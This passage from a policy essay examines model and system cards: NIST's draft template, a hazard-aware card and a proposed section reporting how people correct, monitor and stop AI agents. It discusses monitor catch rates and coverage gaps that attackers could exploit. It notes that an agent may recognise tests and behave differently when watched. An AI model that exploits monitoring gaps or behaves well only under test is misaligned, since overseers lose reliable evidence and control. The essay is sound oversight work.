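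The proposal's many authors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from such a system. These groups also know best where current access falls short, so their interest isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal. The harder problem is that an auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Transluce avoids the conflict by refusing payment, but someone still has to cover its staff costs, and that would be difficult to repeat for every frontier company and major release.

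## Robustness, limitations and human control: the NIST draft and proposals to go further

Stricter test reports and outside assessors can improve the evidence in a card, but the developer still decides which subjects the card covers. NIST is drafting a standard that could make those choices more uniform. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July and has one template for datasets and one for models. It applies to all kinds of AI models, from small predictive tools to large language models.

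### The eight fields

The draft belongs to NIST's "zero drafts" project, in which the agency writes a thorough first version of a standard and then hands it to the private bodies that normally write standards. NIST will send this one to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in AI work at the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. The standards bodies can change anything in it. The standard would be voluntary, and its requirements would bind only developers who claim their cards conform to it.

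The model template has eight top-level fields:

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Enough to tell which model the card describes | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks and settings the model suits, or doesn't | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and other terms | Optional |
| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional |
| Training | Methods and data | Optional |
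| Evaluation | Test results and analyses of risk | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional |
| Governance | The developer's policies and practices | Recommended |

A card that gave only a model's name and version number could therefore conform to the NIST draft. NIST also recommends describing the developer's policies but leaves test results optional, which is odd because a reader choosing a model probably needs the results more.

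An earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), asked for more than the draft published ten months later. It said that developers "should" provide every field, which is a recommendation in the vocabulary of ISO standards. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they kept the new template loose so that it would fit every context, and moved the detail into profiles.

Anyone can write a profile, a document that adapts the template to a particular use. A profile can add fields or raise a field's status from optional to recommended or required, but it can't lower a field's status. A hospital association could write a profile that requires test results from outside hospitals, which HTI-1 also had an entry for. NIST supplies a default profile, which breaks the eight fields into dozens of smaller ones and restores "recommended" status to intended use, design, training, evaluation and maintenance.

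Even under the default profile, a card needs little more than a way to identify the model, a short description, a version number for the card and, in most cases, a licence. A developer can leave out every recommended field and still conform. However, the draft lets certification schemes turn recommendations into requirements.

If a card contains information that matches a field, the developer has to put it in that field or refer to it there. This requirement could help readers even if the developer runs no extra tests. In its September card, for example, Anthropic would have to refer to the multilingual results, which are now hard to find, in the fields for limitations and test results.

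### Safety in the default profile

The default profile covers limitations and robustness more explicitly than the 2019 template does. Whether NIST recommends an entry often depends on what the developer already knows:

| Entry | Status | When NIST recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Conditional | The developer knows of likely uses for which the model is technically unsuitable |
| Limits found in testing | Conditional | Tests revealed gaps that users might not notice |
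| Out-of-scope uses | Optional | |
| Robustness results | Optional | |
| Uncertainty in results | Optional | |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | |
| Risk and impact analyses | Conditional | Someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one |
| Monitoring after release | Recommended | Always |
| Incident reports | Conditional | People were using the model before this version of the card |
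| Decommissioning procedures | Conditional | The developer plans to run the model itself |

The conditions for reporting limitations give developers an incentive not to look for them. A developer who finds that a model fails on blurry photographs should report the failure, but one who never tests such photographs has nothing to report, and the two cards may look equally complete. NIST recommends that developers report test results in general, but the robustness entry, where the missing test would be most visible, is optional.

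The condition for risk analyses has a different problem. A new chatbot almost always meets it, because people have documented harms from many similar models. A developer's analysis would be most useful for the first model of a new kind, but that model is least likely to meet the condition, because nobody outside the company has had a chance to document anything.

The draft is stricter about datasets than about models. If someone has traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, its card must include a risk analysis, but NIST only recommends one for a model. The developer of a dataset with a defined purpose must also report how they checked that it suits that purpose, while there is no equivalent requirement to report how well a model works. Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain the difference, and it may be an inconsistency that a later version will fix.

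No field covers how a person can correct a model during a task, override it or stop it. The entry on monitoring covers how the model's owner watches its performance, for instance by analysing logs. The entry on decommissioning covers how the developer permanently retires a model, including what happens to its data and to other systems that depend on it.

### Comments on the outline

NIST took comments on the July draft until September 16, 2026, and said the next revision might be final. No later version seems to be public yet. The comments that organisations have published on their own sites are mostly about the 2025 outline, but many of their points also apply to the July draft.

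The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, wanted NIST to cover whole systems. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarises CDT's argument that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. CDT also pointed out that "robustness" can mean resistance to deliberate manipulation or consistent performance across test conditions, and asked NIST to address both. The July draft mentions both in a single entry, so a developer could report one and appear to have covered the other.

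Business groups worried more about disclosing too much. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, objected that the outline treated all information as suitable for everyone. It proposed tiers, with plain overviews for the public, technical details for companies that build on a model, and the most information for regulators carrying out investigations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), by contrast, praised the outline for distinguishing between audiences.

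The alliance's complaint about trade secrets is strongest for training data and methods, where nearly all of its examples come from. It is weaker for robustness results. Knowing that a model does badly on phone photographs is important for a customer who uses them and of little use to a competitor.

### A robustness entry

A useful robustness entry can be short. Suppose a company releases Siskin, a model that identifies tomato diseases from photographs of leaves. The company tests it on new photographs from the farms and cameras that supplied the training data, then on photographs that farmers in another region took with their phones. It also tests the model on photographs that a program has altered slightly to make it fail, because some growers might fake a disease to claim insurance.

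| Test | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same farms and cameras | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92% | |
| Farmers' phones, another region | 500 | 390 | 78% | 14 points (10 to 18) |
| Altered to fool the model | 500 | 205 | 41% | 51 points (47 to 55) |

The drop is the accuracy on ordinary photographs minus the accuracy on the others. Its uncertainty depends on the size of both test sets. If *p₁* and *n₁* are the accuracy and number of photographs in the ordinary test, and *p₂* and *n₂* are the same for the phone test, the standard error of the drop is:

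√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*) = √(0.92 × 0.08/2,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) ≈ 0.0195

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop, or about 3.8 percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller test. If that test had only 50 phone photographs and the model got 39 right, the drop would still be 14 points, but the interval would run from about 2 to 26. A farm adviser couldn't tell from that interval whether the problem was trivial or severe.

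Siskin misidentifies 8 percent of ordinary photographs and 22 percent of phone photographs, so an adviser who relies on phone photographs should expect nearly three times as many mistakes as the headline accuracy suggests. The adviser could ask farmers for a second photograph or have a person check the doubtful cases.

The entry doesn't show why accuracy fell. The other region might have worse cameras, or it might have diseases that are harder to recognise. The company could separate these two explanations by photographing the same leaves with both kinds of camera. If accuracy barely differed, buying better cameras would be a waste of money.

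The two kinds of robustness should also be interpreted differently, which is a good reason to follow CDT's advice and keep them separate. The 78 percent is an estimate of how well Siskin does on phone photographs from that region. The 41 percent is how well it did against one method of attack, and a more skilled attacker could lower it further. An average of the two, about 60 percent, would not describe Siskin's performance in either situation.

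The default profile has separate entries for ordinary results, robustness results and uncertainty, so the company would have to split this small table across several entries or link them. Separate entries would let a program search thousands of cards for models with results on shifted data, though they seem fussy for a table this small. The search could not determine whether the shift resembles the one a particular buyer faces.

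### A card that records flaws and fixes

Siskin's entry describes the model as it was on the day of the test. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat propose a card that is updated as people find and fix problems. They borrow the idea from computer security, where each publicly listed flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. A customer can look up the number to see which versions of a program have the flaw, then install one without it.

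Their hazard-aware system card covers a whole AI system. Its essential parts are:

- a blueprint of the system's components, data flows, models and intended scope
- a log of hazards that the developer found before release, with the probability of each and the safeguards against it
- a record of the security flaws and safety hazards fixed in the current version

Each safety hazard gets its own identifier, such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of the abbreviation for "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running count. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would like a central body to assign the numbers, as happens with CVEs. Until one exists, they would let each company number its own hazards, though they admit this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion.

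The example card, at version 1.2, describes an imaginary public chatbot called the AI Health Assistant. After the company notices a spike in complaints, staff discover that users can get dangerously wrong medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team decides that this is a new variant of a known hazard and numbers it ASH-2025-0142.

Engineers then make the separate model that already checks medical questions more sensitive to celebrity names and pop-culture terms. They also add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to refer people to a medical professional when wellness trends come up. On July 23, 2025, the company publishes version 1.3 of the card, which names the hazard, summarises the fix and lists the parts of the system that changed.

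From the record, staff at a clinic that uses the chatbot could see that advice from before July 23 might be unsafe. They could then review any conversations about wellness trends.

But the sample entry omits much of what the clinic would want to know. It doesn't include the date the flaw first appeared, which could have been as early as the first release on February 1, or 172 days before the fix. It doesn't name the older hazard that this one is a variant of. The full incident report is behind an internal link. Most importantly, the company reports that it "strengthened" the safeguards but gives no measure of how well they now work.

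A fix to ordinary software often removes a flaw, but a new line in a chatbot's instructions usually just makes a failure rarer, so the entry should include the remaining risk. With invented numbers, it might read, "Of 400 test questions about celebrity wellness trends, the assistant gave dangerous advice on 60 before the change and 8 after it." In this example, the failure rate fell from 15 to 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 4 percent for the new rate. The clinic could then decide whether to accept 2 percent or block the subject. It would also want to know how many harmless questions the stricter check now refuses.

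Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope. In their earlier work on model cards, which the blueprint follows, the statement of scope partly serves to exclude known issues that the producer can't or doesn't intend to fix. A clear list of these issues is useful to a buyer, but a company could use the scope to keep a recurring failure out of its hazard log. A short log may therefore mean that the system is safe or that its scope is narrow.

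The example also shows why it matters whether a card covers a model or a system. The engineers changed the main model's instructions and the check around it, but they never retrained the model. NIST's draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so a card for the chatbot's main model could have stayed the same while the product became much safer.

### What a section on human control could report

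Any of these templates would need a separate section for controllability. The hazard-aware card comes fairly close to this, since developers would describe safeguards and could note where a person has to approve an action. A forum post, *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, has a compulsory entry for operational constraints, such as usage limits and moderation. It puts human involvement in a short system card, which developers should add if the model is part of a product. For internal use, Charnock and colleagues similarly ask how long models work without a person steering them.

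None of the three sets out a full section on how people correct or stop a system. Such a section could cover four things: whether the system obeys corrections, which actions its software prevents, how much of its activity someone monitors, and how quickly people can stop it. Suppose an online shop uses Dunlin, an imaginary AI agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. Its card might include these results:

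| Subject | Invented entry for Dunlin |
|---|---|
| Response to correction | Staff told Dunlin to stop partway through 500 test tasks; it stopped before its next action in 485 (97%) |
| Limits on actions | The payment software rejects any refund above €50, whatever Dunlin requests |
| Monitoring coverage | A monitor checks every refund and a fifth of emails; it caught 41 of 50 bad refunds that testers had planted (82%) |
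| Time to stop | In 30 drills, Dunlin stopped within 40 seconds of someone pressing the stop button |
| Staffing | Someone responds to alerts from 8 am to 8 pm |

A shop owner can combine these entries to estimate the worst likely loss. If Dunlin malfunctioned and issued a €50 refund every ten seconds, it would pay out only about €200 in the 40 seconds after someone pressed the stop button. If the fault began at 8 pm and nobody noticed until 8 am, it would issue 4,320 refunds, worth €216,000. Cutting the stopping time from 40 seconds to 10 would make almost no difference to that loss, so the sensible response is to set a nightly cap on refunds or pay someone to watch the alerts.

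Limits on actions are probably the most dependable of these entries, because the payment software enforces them even if the model misbehaves. The 97 percent for corrections needs more caution because Dunlin might have recognised the tasks as tests, a problem that already affects alignment results in frontier system cards. A developer could reduce this risk by also counting how often Dunlin obeyed when staff interrupted it in real work.

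Monitoring coverage is also easy to misread. A monitor that reads every refund but catches 82 percent of the bad ones will miss nearly one in five. It reads only 20 percent of emails, so even if it judged emails equally well, it would catch only about 16 percent of the bad ones (0.2 × 0.82). A card that reported "all refunds monitored" would be accurate but would omit the two most important numbers, the catch rate and the share of emails monitored.

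### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has published a figure for how quickly it can stop a model. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the company described its safeguards for models in research, internal use and outside use. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

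This number would make a good card entry because an assessor could check it with a stopwatch. A regulator could also set an upper limit on it, which is impossible with a statement such as "we maintain robust human oversight".

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. As with Dunlin, that time could be by far the longest part. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. A card entry should state how many drills the company ran, whether 35 seconds was the slowest result or a target, and whether the halt worked every time.

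OpenAI has been less precise about monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's expanded system covers all use of Astra, as well as training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models, but didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors. The overhead would be about 10 percent of all the computing it uses to run models if that share were half, and about 2 percent if it were a tenth.

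Readers would need to know that share to judge how much activity could go unmonitored. The cost also gives a company a reason to reduce coverage later, so the entry would need regular updates.

### Models and systems again

The 35-second halt depends on OpenAI's own machines, software and staff. If the company released the same model with open weights, a user running it on a laptop could stop it only by the means the laptop provided. Of Dunlin's entries, only the response to correction is partly a property of the model, and it also depends on the instructions and tools the shop gives the model.

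NIST's draft leaves these matters out for that reason. Amironesei and Dunietz judge that documentation of whole systems is less mature, and say they found no principled way to include some components, such as filters, while excluding others. They invite reviewers to suggest one. CDT had answered the same argument in 2025, saying that researchers had already proposed several frameworks for documenting systems. Both are partly right. Proposals exist, including Meta's system card and the hazard-aware card, but people have much less experience using them than using model cards.

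The boundary is less firm than the draft's definition suggests, because the default profile already has entries for monitoring, incident reports and decommissioning, all of which depend more on an organisation and its software than on a model's parameters. An optional entry on how the operator halts the model would go only slightly further. NIST could recommend it, as the draft does the entry on decommissioning procedures, when the developer plans to deploy and operate the model.

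Developers wouldn't have to wait for NIST, because the draft lets them add their own top-level fields. A profile for AI agents could require a control field from everyone who claims to follow it. Developers of open-weight models could use the field to explain which controls the user has to supply.

### The costs of longer cards

Amironesei and Dunietz note that adding detail to a card can overwhelm readers, make the card more work to keep current, and give useful information to attackers. They leave each organisation to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

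To make model cards easier to read, they suggest writing separate versions for different audiences, or a layered card that shows the summary first and the details on request. They acknowledge that separate versions take more work. The tables for Siskin and Dunlin have eight rows in total, so covering robustness and control need not add much length. Readers could still misunderstand the tables, so a sentence of advice under each would probably help more than further numbers. For Siskin it could be "Have a person check diagnoses made from phone photographs."

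The forum post estimates that its card would take 4 to 10 hours to write and about an hour for each update. The writing alone would take 6 to 15 times as long as the 40 minutes spent on each card in the Hugging Face download experiment. A company could easily spend that time on a product, but it is a lot to ask of a hobbyist. Part of the time would go on evidence that most cards lack. Developers would have to list at least three unsafe uses, describe at least one context in which the model does worse than a baseline, and link each performance claim to the exact data and code behind it.

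Sidhpurwala and colleagues would reduce the work by generating the card automatically whenever a company builds a new version of its system. Software would collect model versions, test results, filter settings and known hazards from existing records, and could block a release if a hazard had no fix or plan listed. This should work well for facts that are already recorded, but not for untested limitations. For instance, the software could log the result of every halt drill and put the latest time on the card.

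Outdated entries on control could be especially dangerous. If a shop's staff rely on a card that lists a 40-second stop time for Dunlin, but a software update in March broke the stop button, they may not prepare any other safeguards. Each entry should therefore include the date it was last tested. NIST's draft partly addresses this, since it requires a version number for the card and advises developers to show when they last updated any information gathered after release.

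The Business Software Alliance warned that detailed documentation could give attackers a roadmap. Sidhpurwala and colleagues answer that critics once made the same argument about open-source software, and that openness led people to find and fix flaws faster. They would publish the design, the test methods and broad descriptions of hazards, but share red-teaming prompts, filter thresholds and working attack methods only with trusted recipients.

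The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. A published flaw in a program usually becomes harmless once users install the fix, but a new jailbreak may keep working in modified forms, especially against open-weight models, which developers can't recall. Still, the proposed division works reasonably well for the entries discussed here. A fraudster could learn from Siskin's 41 percent figure that altered photographs often work, but not how to alter them, and the 35-second figure would be of little use to an attacker.

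Dunlin's monitoring entry is the hardest case because anyone who reads that the shop checks only a fifth of emails knows where to concentrate an attack. The shop could publish the overall detection rate and give the breakdown to its insurer or an assessor. It could also check more emails, which would make the entry safer to publish.
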